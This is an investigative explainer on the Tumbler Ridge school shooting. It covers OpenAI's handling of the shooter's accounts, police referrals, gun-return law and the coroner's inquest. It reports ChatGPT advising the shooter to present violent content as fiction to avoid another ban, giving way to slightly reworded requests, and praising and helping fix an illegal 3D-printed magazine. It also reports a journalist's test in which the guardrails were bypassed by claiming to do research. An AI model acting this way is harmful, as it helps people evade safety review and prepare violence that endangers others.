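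OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, or roughly 63,000 a quarter, about 300 times the number of violence referrals. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, while violence referrals are voluntary. The gap also exists because software can recognise a known image far more easily than a person's intentions, and someone has to read the chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to review.

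OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

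The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, describes what may be the same case. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had begun writing about their break-up in March. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which checked on the woman and arrested him. He later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

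The Florida case is good evidence that a referral can reach the police in time to be useful. But neither case is much evidence about the new criteria, because both men allegedly named their intended victims and the Florida man gave a deadline, so OpenAI might well have reported them under the old approach. Testing the new criteria would take a case like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025, where staff are frightened by someone who has not given details of a plan.

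In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an officer can't tell whether the chatbot was discouraging the user, playing along with a story or supplying ideas. OpenAI may leave out the replies to limit what it discloses, but police need them to judge how serious a threat is.

More data should come in early 2027, when OpenAI has promised to publish the first of its six-monthly safety reports. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, so the report may leave questions about the October figure unanswered.

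### Did ChatGPT still help someone who hinted at violence?

Reporting dangerous users is a second line of defence, after the guardrails that are supposed to make ChatGPT refuse to help them. Mother Jones tested those guardrails on 14 April 2026, two months after the attack. Its reporter, who had studied mass shootings for 14 years, posed as a user preparing for one but never stated outright an intention to kill. ChatGPT resisted on the first account. On a new account, it gave encouragement and tactical advice during a conversation of about 20 minutes, even as the hints became hard to miss. The guardrails came back towards the end, but the reporter got around them again by claiming to be doing research.

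The magazine published the results in May. An expert in assessing violent threats, who reviewed the full exchange on condition of anonymity, called the results "very disturbing" and said the guardrails were sporadic at best. OpenAI replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. It would not answer questions about the test, including whether its automated system had flagged the account.

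That unanswered question matters for Tumbler Ridge. If the system flagged the conversation within minutes and sent it to a reviewer, OpenAI would at least have had a chance to act when the guardrails failed. If it flagged nothing, no human would have seen the chat, and new referral criteria would have made no difference.

One reporter's experience on two accounts shows that ChatGPT could fail in this way for a user without technical skill, and on a new account, which is also how a banned user would come back. It cannot show how often such failures happen. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care. However, it published long extracts from the conversation, and OpenAI did not dispute them in the replies the magazine reported.

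OpenAI has since announced tighter limits. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) lists the measures from OpenAI's 30 October post, which the company said would start to take effect within weeks. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever reason they offer for asking, including research. It will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account of a user who repeatedly triggers this. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. These changes address several of the weaknesses that the April test exposed, but there is no known rerun of the test to show whether they work.

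OpenAI now also has an option short of calling the police. Since July, it has alerted parents when it shuts down their child's account over violence, if they have already linked their account to the child's. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so she may have been 17 when OpenAI banned her, but the company did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. The alerts also depend on OpenAI's systems sending them. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that parents received no alerts when testers using more than a dozen newly linked accounts explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

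## Did the shooter use ChatGPT to plan the attack?

The shooter probably used ChatGPT for some of her preparations, although Eby had little public evidence for saying so in May. A journalist who has since read large parts of her chat history reported that she asked ChatGPT about school shootings on the day of the attack, and that it had earlier helped her with a gun accessory. US prosecutors allege that she spent about three months preparing the attack with someone she had met online.

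The answer depends largely on what "plan" means. People who say that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plan the shooting may mean only that she discussed gun violence with it. They may mean that she sought information useful in an attack, or that she planned this particular attack with it. Some also mean that its answers contributed to the deaths. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

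| Claim | Evidence in May 2026 | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| She discussed gun violence with ChatGPT | Strong | Overwhelming |
| She sought information useful for an attack | Thin: plausible, but no chats were public | Strong, though nearly all of it comes from one journalist |
| She planned this attack with ChatGPT | Weak: OpenAI denied seeing a plan in the banned account, and nothing was known about the other | Fairly good for some preparations, weak for the choice of target |
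| ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths | Allegations only | Possible but unproven |

The shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack only if it helped her decide or prepare some part of what she did on 10 February, such as the place, the time or the weapons. Showing a general interest in massacres isn't enough, and neither is asking a question that a crime novelist might ask.

### What the public knew in May

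By May there was strong evidence that she had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI had confirmed the ban, and Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that the company's system had flagged "extensive activity" involving gun violence scenarios.

Beyond that, people were mostly guessing. In April, the reporter Bob Mackin complained in *What does ChatGPT know about Jesse Van Rootselaar?* that the public still did not know what she had asked ChatGPT or how it had answered.

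David Riedman (2026), in *ChatGPT helped the Canadian school shooter plot an attack*, wrote on 21 February that the shooter had used the chatbot "to discuss the plot". Riedman researches school shootings, so his sense of what such chats usually mean deserves some weight. But he was writing the day after the Journal's story, and he seems to have inferred a plot because software and staff had flagged her messages. Eby's explanation, published in May, had the same weakness.

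The victims' lawyers also alleged planning before any chats were public. A March claim on behalf of Maya Gebala, the 12-year-old with the brain injury, accused OpenAI of knowing about the shooter's "long-range planning", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* (2026). Bond reported that in April her lawyers alleged OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase reads like the name of a category in OpenAI's software, and if it is one, the software could have applied it to violent conversations that contained no plan. The April plaintiffs also alleged that ChatGPT had played a crucial role in the attack, according to Michigan Public (2026). No court had tested any of these allegations.

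OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge in February that the logs had not indicated active or imminent planning of violence. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the eight months between its review and the attack give her statement some support. The gap makes it less likely that the shooter had settled the details by June, though it doesn't rule out an early plan. Some attackers do prepare for that long, and the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 took about a year.

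Wood was describing the account that OpenAI had banned. The company had not disclosed what was in the shooter's second account. If the shooter had worked on the attack with ChatGPT in the final weeks before it, those conversations would have been in that second account. In May, the public had some evidence that the shooter was not using ChatGPT to plan the attack in June 2025, but almost none about the months just before the attack.

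### What the police told the court

The police had more information. In August a group of news organisations won access to hundreds of heavily redacted pages of court documents, including three applications for warrants or orders that police had filed by early March, about two months before Eby's speech.

On 11 February, investigators asked to search the family home and the car that Van Rootselaar had driven to the school. On 20 February, ten days after the attack, they asked to search phones, laptops, cameras and memory cards for material such as suicide notes, manifestos and journal entries, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

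Police asked for OpenAI's records on 6 March. The FBI had told the RCMP on 15 February that OpenAI had found two accounts it believed were the shooter's, according to CJDC-TV's *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). OpenAI says it found the second account only after police named her on 11 February, so it must have found it within about four days. It had therefore known about that account for at least five days when it confirmed the June ban to the Journal, and for at least 11 when it told the public about the account on 26 February.

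Constable Jonathan Paquin, who wrote the applications, said that OpenAI had told police, without being asked, that the accounts "contain relevant information to this investigation". The company had not said this publicly. But investigators would consider almost any violent message from the shooter relevant, because it bears on her state of mind. OpenAI's statement makes it somewhat more likely that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack, but doesn't show that she did.

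On 3 March Paquin asked Jeff Shih, an OpenAI lawyer, how the company stores users' prompts and the model's responses, which suggests that police wanted both sides of the shooter's chats. A judge signed the order on 6 March and gave OpenAI 14 days to comply, so police should have had the chats by about 20 March.

That schedule fits poorly with Eby's remark on 26 February that police already had the transcripts. OpenAI may have handed some over voluntarily, but the passage CFJC Today quoted mentions only that it told police the accounts existed and were relevant. Eby may have assumed that police had the messages because they knew about the accounts.

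Paquin also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenAI was "not under investigation for the named offence". Police had to address this point because, under Canada's Criminal Code, a judge cannot make this kind of order against someone who is under investigation for the offence. The statement means that in March police did not suspect OpenAI of committing the crime. It has no bearing on whether ChatGPT's answers were useful to the shooter or whether the company was negligent.

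The dates in the order don't help much either. CJDC-TV reported that police asked for data from two periods that both ended in February, one of them on the day of the attack. But OpenAI had banned one of the accounts the previous June, so the end of a period is weak evidence of when she last used an account. The public versions of the documents omit the start dates and most of what police wrote about the accounts.

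### Why the province didn't have the chats

On 21 September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province had sued OpenAI in California. She also confirmed that OpenAI had refused the government's request for the chat history and said "we should all be asking them why," according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

If Eby's government was still asking for the chats in September, it is very unlikely to have had a full copy in May. His most likely source of any private information is therefore a police briefing. Officers may well have told him something, since they should have had the records for nearly eight weeks by then. However, the RCMP said in July that it was holding back details to protect a possible prosecution, which would also have been a reason to tell a premier as little as possible. If Eby was briefed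 on the chats, he has not publicly described the briefing.

OpenAI's refusal is poor evidence of what the chats contained. By September it faced dozens of lawsuits over the shooting, which gave it reason to withhold the records until a court ordered it to produce them, whether they were damning or harmless. In the statement to CTV News that Weichel quoted, OpenAI offered sympathy and promised to work with governments, but did not explain the decision.

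A fairer criticism of OpenAI is that it told the public its conclusion about the banned account but withheld the conversations anyone would need to check that conclusion. Until the ruling against keeping the logs secret takes full effect, outsiders have to rely on what one journalist has seen.

### What Mother Jones found in the chats

Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of Mother Jones, published the first detailed account of the conversations on 24 September, three days after Sharma's announcement. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. His report covers both of the shooter's ChatGPT accounts, with material from before the June 2025 ban and from the months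 after it.

According to Follman (2026), Van Rootselaar used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's system had flagged her and suggested that she present violent material as fictional in future. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, carried by the British Columbia news site The Tyee on 3 November, quotes one of ChatGPT's replies: "You can still be twisted." ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she could often get an answer by repeating or slightly rewording them.

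The accounts also contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. She had uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. In one exchange she asked for a scenario about an attack on a college campus. ChatGPT declined at first, then produced one after she changed the wording slightly, and discussed how many people such an attack might kill. Her last exchanges, on the day of the shooting, were about the times of day when school shootings happen.

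This is strong evidence that she sought information useful for an attack. The obvious innocent explanation is that she was writing fiction. Her statement that a scene was fictional is very weak evidence for this, because ChatGPT had recommended that description as a way to avoid another ban. OpenAI's reviewers would have had the same difficulty judging whether she was writing fiction if they had seen the second account.

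The evidence that she was planning this attack is more mixed. The campus scenario involved a place she did not attack, and it could have been one of many fantasies. None of the exchanges that Vennavally-Rao described mentions Tumbler Ridge or its school. The questions on 10 February are much stronger evidence. She asked about the timing of school shootings and carried one out the same day, so she was very probably thinking about her own. She may have been choosing when to begin, or she may have already decided and wanted to compare herself with earlier killers.

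Follman has read portions of the chat history, and whoever supplied them may have chosen the worst. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out that his article does not describe its sources, so readers cannot judge their motives. These limits cast more doubt on how typical an exchange was than on whether it took place. A few alarming conversations among thousands of ordinary ones would suggest a different relationship with the chatbot than months of daily rehearsal. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, writes that the shooter entertained ideas of mass violence with ChatGPT "for months", but that does not establish how often.

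The second limit is that most stories about the chats retell Follman's. CTV, Futurism and The Canadian Press reported his findings, and the article in The Tyee appears to republish the September report. Sharma said the report shocked her, but her reaction does not confirm its contents, because the province had no copy of the chats to check it against.

OpenAI could have disputed the report or supplied the missing context. Follman told CTV that he had asked the company for interviews and sent it several rounds of detailed questions over months, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. He said it declined to answer any of his questions about this reporting. Declining to answer isn't an admission, especially for a company facing lawsuits. But OpenAI has the records that would show whether the quotations were false, and if they were, it would have had good reason to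 say so.

### The report on weapon accessories

In a second report, published in Mother Jones in November, Follman described ChatGPT advising Van Rootselaar on 3D-printed accessories in the months before the attack, according to Emily Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026). She had illegally printed a large ammunition magazine, the part of a gun that holds its cartridges. ChatGPT allegedly called the design "super cute", gave advice on testing it and later helped her with a fault.

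This is better evidence of preparation than the fantasies are, because it concerns a real object. Someone who only wants to write about a shooting doesn't need to check that a magazine works. Gun enthusiasts also print and test parts, so it doesn't prove that she planned to attack the school, but she was doing it while fantasising about mass murder. Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, a newsletter about gun violence, quoted Follman's statement that the shooter also used ChatGPT to discuss homemade explosives and methods of suicide "during the same time period".

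Some of the coverage went further than the findings. In Joveski's headline, ChatGPT gave advice on "making 3D-printed weapons", but the article is about accessories. Armed with Reason wrote that the chatbot's advice had helped the shooter "build the guns and plan the tragedy". Help with a magazine is serious, and it is a good reason to think that ChatGPT had a part in her preparations, but it is much less than helping her build a gun. Eby's claim may have grown in a similar way, as people repeated an alarming fact in slightly stronger words.

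### The planning on Discord

Any account of the planning now has to include James Cody Bryant of Bellingham, Washington. On 6 October, US prosecutors announced his arrest for conspiracy to murder. He has not been convicted, and the following account is the prosecution's.

According to the criminal complaint, Bryant and Van Rootselaar met in 2023 on Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats. From November 2025 until the day of the attack, they discussed preparations in private messages on Discord, a messaging service. On 6 January, Van Rootselaar asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. Bryant allegedly promised not to tell anyone.

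Prosecutors allege that Bryant later sent her money for equipment and agreed to broadcast the attack. The day before, the shooter reportedly said she did not want to go ahead unless she was certain someone would livestream it. After the shooter had killed her mother and half-brother, Bryant allegedly told her how to start the family's car so that she could get to the school. Investigators also wrote in the complaint that Bryant had tried to talk her out of the attack.

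If these dates are right, they support OpenAI's account of the June review. The company banned the shooter's first account about five months before the period when prosecutors say she was preparing, and about seven months before she raised the school as an alternative to the mall. In June, she could hardly have given ChatGPT a settled plan to attack the school if she was still considering a mall the following winter. Roblox, the online gaming platform, also found that she had made a game there simulating a mall shooting, which fits with an earlier interest in malls.

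The second account is different because the shooter was still using it on the day of the attack. She could have discussed the target with Bryant and asked ChatGPT about equipment in the same week. Prosecutors wrote the complaint to justify charging Bryant, so it is a poor guide to how much the shooter relied on anything else.

The complaint also makes Follman's September report more credible. He had written that the chats included discussion of notoriety and explosives. Two weeks later, prosecutors relying largely on a different set of messages alleged that the shooter had insisted on a livestream and had set off a homemade explosive device at the school. The match is not conclusive, because some of these details could have been circulating among people close to the case, but it would be a surprising coincidence if his material were fake.

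The two sets of evidence differ on the choice of target. The Discord messages reportedly show her raising the switch to the school and asking for a promise of secrecy. No reported ChatGPT exchange shows her making a decision like that. On present evidence, she discussed with Bryant whether and where to attack, and used ChatGPT to get information, to get help with equipment and to share her fantasies. The full logs, if published, could change this conclusion.

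None of this was public in May. The RCMP had said in February that it believed she acted alone, so a listener at the Web Summit could easily have assumed that only a chatbot helped her plan the attack.

### Did ChatGPT's answers contribute to the deaths?

ChatGPT could have contributed to the attack by making the shooter more able or more willing to kill. The 3D-printed magazine is the best available evidence that it made her more able. ChatGPT's advice about the magazine caused deaths only if she used the magazine in the attack, it worked because of the advice, and it let her shoot people who would otherwise have escaped.

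The public evidence does not establish any of these steps. The FBI said the modified rifle she used at the school had a 3D-printed part, but it identified that part as a grip. CFJC Today reported that the gun-control group PolySeSouvient complained that the court documents released in August did not reveal whether she had used high-capacity magazines. Police found an empty shotgun near the bodies of her mother and half-brother, so the printed magazine probably had nothing to do with their deaths, and this argument concerns at most the six people killed at the school.

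She might also have solved the problem without ChatGPT. She had posted videos of herself shooting, and people discuss printed gun parts on plenty of online forums. This weakens the case against ChatGPT but doesn't refute it, because someone on a forum might have asked what the part was for, or taken days to reply, and she might have given up. Whether she would have given up or found the same help elsewhere is speculation.

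Her questions on the day of the attack probably made less difference. She had been a pupil at the school and would have known roughly when its classrooms were full. Even if she used ChatGPT's answers to choose a time, she probably learned little new from them.

It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT made her more willing. In lawsuits filed in September, the victims allege that the chatbot induced her to carry out the attack, according to The Guardian (2026). Follman's reports give this some support, because a chatbot that joins in someone's fantasies and compliments her illegal gun part may make mass murder feel more acceptable. The effect could be strong for an 18-year-old who is awake at night with nobody else to talk to.

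But she had other sources of encouragement. About five months before the attack, she joined a web forum devoted to videos of real deaths. One of her posts described watching violent content as addictive, and she had recently looked at the profile of an American school shooter, the radio website SeekYourSounds reported. She also had a long history of mental illness. If she really would not have gone ahead without a promise to livestream the attack, Bryant's agreement mattered more directly than anything ChatGPT is known to have written.

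The best test would be to put the shooter's ChatGPT logs and Discord messages in order by date. The case that the chatbot contributed would be much stronger if she repeatedly took an idea from ChatGPT and then raised it with Bryant or acted on it, and weaker if she had already made each decision before asking ChatGPT about it. The coroner's inquest could make that comparison, but it would need both records in full, including the times ChatGPT refused to help and the times Bryant tried to talk her out of the attack.

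## Could a warning have prevented the attack?

A call from OpenAI in June 2025 could have prevented the attack, but the chance was probably below 50%. In September, the province asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). This is much easier to defend than the claim that a call *would* have prevented the attack, because it requires only one plausible way the call could have changed the outcome.

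The most obvious way a warning could have prevented the attack was by leading police to remove the guns from the house. The province's claim assumes that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police, but four more steps had to follow. Police had to connect the account with the right household, have legal grounds to act, remove the guns, and keep them out of the house for the eight months until February. Even if each step was likely, all four together may not have been. If each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, for example, the chance of all four would have been about 41 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, and a police visit might have helped in other ways, such as by alerting the shooter's mother to what her daughter had been writing.

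### What the authorities already knew

The RCMP already knew, without a warning from OpenAI, that Van Rootselaar was mentally unwell and that her family had owned guns. Officers had gone to the home several times over the years because of her mental health, McDonald said the day after the attack. They had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and she was sometimes taken to hospital, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

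In 2023 the shooter spent weeks in treatment in Prince George, the main city of northern British Columbia. US prosecutors say she had two stays in institutions as a danger to herself, according to the Associated Press' *Texts show U.S. resident charged in Canada school shooting isn’t a danger* (2026). The FBI's complaint against Bryant links the shooter's institutionalisation to a fire she set in her room, which would have endangered the rest of the family too. Police last visited the home over her mental health in spring 2025, when the concerns included self-harm. That was at most a few months before OpenAI banned her account in June.

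McDonald said that police had also seized guns from the home "a couple of years ago" and that the lawful owner got them back after petitioning a court. Police have not publicly named the owner, but CJDC-TV's *Why were confiscated guns returned to home of suspect before Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that the guns belonged to someone else in the household, not Van Rootselaar. Her minor's licence, which lets a young person borrow an ordinary rifle or shotgun but not own one, had expired in 2024. Her mother had a valid licence and no registered guns, but Canada does not require owners to register most rifles and shotguns, so police could learn little from the registry about what was in the house.

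### When did the guns come back?

A tip in June 2025 could have influenced the decision to return the guns only if it came before that decision. In February, the RCMP did not say when the guns were returned. A relative told The Globe and Mail that they came back about a month before the shooting, which would mean January 2026.

The FBI's evidence suggests an earlier return. In December 2025, Van Rootselaar allegedly complained to Bryant that police had knocked the sight of her SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that remains legal in Canada, out of line when they "roughly confiscated it", according to *New details in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting fuel calls to ban SKS* (Trinh, 2026). If the message is genuine, she had the rifle back before January. Bryant also told officers that Van Rootselaar had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe about six months before the attack and hidden them in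 her room, according to *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (The Canadian Press, 2026). If the SKS was one of them, it was in the safe by about August 2025.

A photograph may put the date even earlier. Castanet reported that in August 2024 the shooter's mother posted a picture on Facebook of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet and suggested target practice. Police may have already returned these guns, not yet seized them, or never taken them.

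| When the guns came back | Evidence | What a referral in June 2025 could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | The RCMP's rough date for the seizure and perhaps the 2024 photograph | Prompted a second seizure, but not stopped the return |
| Between June and August 2025 | Compatible with the alleged theft from the safe, but a narrow window | Given police a new reason to oppose the return |
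| About January 2026 | One relative's account, which conflicts with the December message | Given police the same reason and months to use it |

The evidence is thin, but it best fits the guns having been returned before June 2025. The relative may have been thinking of other guns, or may have misremembered in the days after the killings. If the earlier date is right, the guns may also have been in the house when police visited in spring 2025.

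### Did she use a gun that police had returned?

On 13 February McDonald said that police had never seized the shotgun believed to have killed the shooter's mother and half-brother, or the "main firearm" used at the school. On 24 November Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported an allegation that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the attack, which contradicts the natural reading of McDonald's account. Two days later CBC News reported on how owners recover guns that police have seized over mental-health concerns.

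Both accounts could be accurate. Police found two guns at the school, and McDonald ruled out an earlier seizure only for the main one, so Van Rootselaar might have brought a returned gun as her second weapon. But she allegedly wrote that she intended to carry out her "plan" with an SKS that police had confiscated and returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). It would be a little odd if she had planned to use that gun but brought it only as her second weapon.

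McDonald also made his statement early in the investigation. Police described one of the school guns as a modified handgun on 11 February and as a modified rifle two days later, when McDonald said the origin of the main gun was unknown. Police can check a serial number against their seizure records without knowing where a gun came from, so he could still have been right, but later tracing could have changed what police knew.

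The RCMP's later statements have neither corrected nor repeated the February account. In July the force said in its *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) that it was still completing its firearms assessments. Bronskill (2026) reported in *Secrecy and accountability ‘can coexist’* that five gun-control groups wrote to Commissioner Mike Duheme on 14 September to ask for the details, arguing that verified information could help fix failures in gun law or its enforcement. Duheme refused because the investigation was still active, Bronskill (2026) reported in *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*. Gary Anandasangaree, the federal public safety minister, said in October that it would be "irresponsible" to name the guns and that the decision was "absolutely not" political.

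The police have an interest in staying quiet, because a returned gun at the school would raise questions about their work. But Bryant's arrest that October showed that there was a prosecution to protect. On the present evidence, Van Rootselaar probably took a returned gun to the school, but it is unknown whether she killed anyone with it.

### What could police have done with a tip?

Police could probably have connected the account to the household easily, because OpenAI could match its accounts to the shooter's name and local officers already knew her. Even if sending the tip through the FBI had delayed it by a few days, the delay would hardly have mattered.

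An arrest was unlikely, because describing violence to a chatbot is not in itself a crime. But the Mental Health Act lets officers take someone to be examined who appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers can rely on information they receive as well as on what they see. One medical certificate allows a hospital to hold a patient for up to 48 hours, and a second extends that to a month, which doctors can renew. But a doctor who found her calm in June might well have sent her home.

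Firearms law allowed longer-lasting restrictions. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, police can seize guns if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person's possession of them puts anyone at risk. They normally need a warrant, but can act without one when the danger makes getting one impracticable. A judge then hears the case and can order the guns forfeited and ban the person from having any for up to five years.

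These guns belonged to someone else, so a ban on Van Rootselaar, who no longer had a licence, would not by itself have removed them from the safe. Since 2023, however, anyone has been able to ask a court for an emergency ban, and a judge can also order someone who lives with a banned person to keep their guns elsewhere. Both emergency orders last up to 30 days, so police or relatives would have needed longer ones to protect the school in February. Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that police may also seize guns if an unlicensed member of the household has access to the safe. Officers could easily have checked this on a visit in June, without having to decide whether she meant what she typed.

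Even if a warning had led police to seize the guns, the owner could have tried to get them back. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, said that owners very rarely get seized guns back, particularly in cases involving young people. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer who now chairs a justice studies programme, said they might if the unwell person is on suitable medication and has had no incidents for a couple of years, or if that person has moved out. Neither situation fits well with what is known of Van Rootselaar, who was still living at home and whose mental health brought police to the house in spring 2025.

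An owner can also win on procedure. In *R. v. Jackson* (Brecknell, 2024), a judge in Prince George ruled on a man's application for the return of items that the RCMP had seized. He argued that police had failed to apply for more time to hold them and that nobody had begun a case in which they might be needed. An argument like that can succeed without anyone showing that a home has become safer. Nobody has said publicly which argument the owner in Tumbler Ridge used. A court has sealed documents that could explain the seizure and the return, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

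### Why a call might have worked

The shooter had spent several days describing gun violence against other people to ChatGPT, which OpenAI knew and the police apparently did not. Most of what is public about her record concerns danger to herself. An officer who read those messages alongside the earlier seizure and the hospital stays would have had a much stronger case to take to a judge than either the company or the police had alone. This is the best argument for the province's claim, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI having found a specific plan.

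June was also a good time to intervene. If Bryant's account is right, Van Rootselaar had not yet moved guns from the safe to her room, so a search then would have been more likely to find them. She also had not yet begun the daily exchange with Bryant that prosecutors describe. The two sent each other nearly 74,000 Discord messages from August 2025 until the attack, and prosecutors say the pair tested the livestream that August and again in January.

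She may also have been open to being stopped. She would reportedly have called off the attack if she couldn't livestream it, which suggests she wasn't fully committed, and losing her guns would have been a far bigger obstacle than that. She might have looked for other guns, but they would not have been easy to get for an 18-year-old without a licence in a small northern town.

### Why it might have been one more warning

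Police had visited the house repeatedly and taken the shooter for assessment more than once, and she still ended up with guns. If the seized guns were back in the house by spring 2025, officers who responded to a report of self-harm either left them there or did not learn of them. A warning from OpenAI about violent conversations with no named target might only have led to another visit, assessment and entry in her file.

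The search might also have missed a gun. Police had never seized the shotgun used at the home, so either they missed it in the earlier seizure or it arrived afterwards. In 2025, Van Rootselaar sent Bryant photographs showing a gun that Frank Grosspietsch, a retired RCMP weapons officer, identified as a KRISS Vector, a submachine gun that Canada banned in 2024. If McDonald was right that police had never held the main gun used at the school, refusing to return the seized guns would not have taken it from her. Only a wider search could have done that, and only if the gun was already in the house.

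Bryant's defence gives another reason for doubt. Bryant, who has pleaded not guilty, saw far more of Van Rootselaar's thinking than OpenAI's reviewers did. But the defence lawyers say that for most of the correspondence, Bryant believed Van Rootselaar was a decent person who would not act on her violent thoughts. The lawyers have an obvious reason to say so, and prosecutors describe a conspiracy. On 7 December a judge refused for the second time to release Bryant, although she said the defence's arguments had made it a closer call. If the defence is even partly right, an officer who had read a few days of chats and met a polite teenager at the door could easily have reached the same conclusion as Bryant.

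The phrase "one telephone call" fits Bryant's situation better than OpenAI's. In January Van Rootselaar allegedly named her old school as a possible target, and on the day of the attack she wrote to Bryant after killing her family. Prosecutor Todd Greenberg told the judge that Bryant then had a choice, and that "Choice A" was to "call the cops". The defence says Bryant did not know that Van Rootselaar was heading for a school. Even so, a caller with those messages could have told police who she was, that she had killed, and perhaps where she was likely to go. Preventing the attack would not then have depended on officers keeping guns out of a house for eight months.

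### Did the focus on OpenAI spare the province?

The guns drew questions before the public knew about the ChatGPT account. On 12 February Elenore Sturko, an independent member of the provincial legislature and former RCMP officer, asked why the guns had been returned and what arguments the owner had made. She said Sharma, the attorney general, might need to press the federal government to toughen section 117.04.

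Others thought the law was already strong enough. Wendy Cukier, president of the Coalition for Gun Control, said "we have the tools" and that the question was whether officials were prepared to use them. Rod Giltaca of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, which usually opposes Cukier's group, agreed that Van Rootselaar should never have had access to guns and asked the RCMP how she got it. Because both sides of Canada's gun debate criticized the decision about that access, it deserves at least as much attention as OpenAI's decision.

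The province has given it less. Neufeld made a similar complaint about mental health in March, although Eby had acknowledged problems there too. No victim's family is known to have accused Eby of using OpenAI as a distraction, and the families' lawsuits are against the company. On 11 February Eby said that he had "a lot of questions" about the guns himself, and he later promised to use any process available to the province to get answers. When Russ Grabb, a retired RCMP superintendent, called for the release of everything, Sharma replied that the police were investigating and that she and Eby would make sure any remaining questions were answered.

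That was a reasonable answer in February, since judges decide whether to return guns in contested cases and Eby could not have ordered a court to unseal its files. But the province employs the prosecutors who usually appear in such cases, so one of its lawyers may have been in court when the owner asked for the guns back.

To argue in the lawsuit that one call could have prevented the killings, the province has to argue that its own police and health services would have acted effectively on a new warning. OpenAI can reply that those services had already received several warnings. The province's best answer is that none of the earlier warnings was about shooting other people. The sealed files could show whether that is true.

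### The coroner's inquest

Baidwan, the chief coroner, ordered an inquest into most of these questions in early March. It will examine how Van Rootselaar got the weapons, whether public systems failed, what mental-health care is available in remote areas and what role AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and can recommend changes, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible.

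The inquest is better placed than the lawsuits to test the province's claim, because it can look at the police, the hospitals and OpenAI together. The most useful evidence would be when and why the guns were returned, and testimony from the officers who visited in spring 2025 about what they would have done with the chats. Baidwan said that the police investigation would not limit the inquest and that the inquest would not have to wait behind the backlog of other cases. But in July the RCMP still called it "upcoming", and no hearing date is known.

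## What reporting rule did Eby ask for, and would it work?

Eby asked for a federal law requiring every AI company operating in Canada to tell the police about users who were planning violence with its tools. He usually described it in a sentence or two, and no draft clause from his government is known, so most of the details needed to judge whether it would work are missing. The most important one is what would trigger a report. If the law had covered only people planning an attack, OpenAI could have complied in June 2025 without telling the police about the account it banned, because it says it saw no credible and imminent planning there.

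### What would a company have to report?

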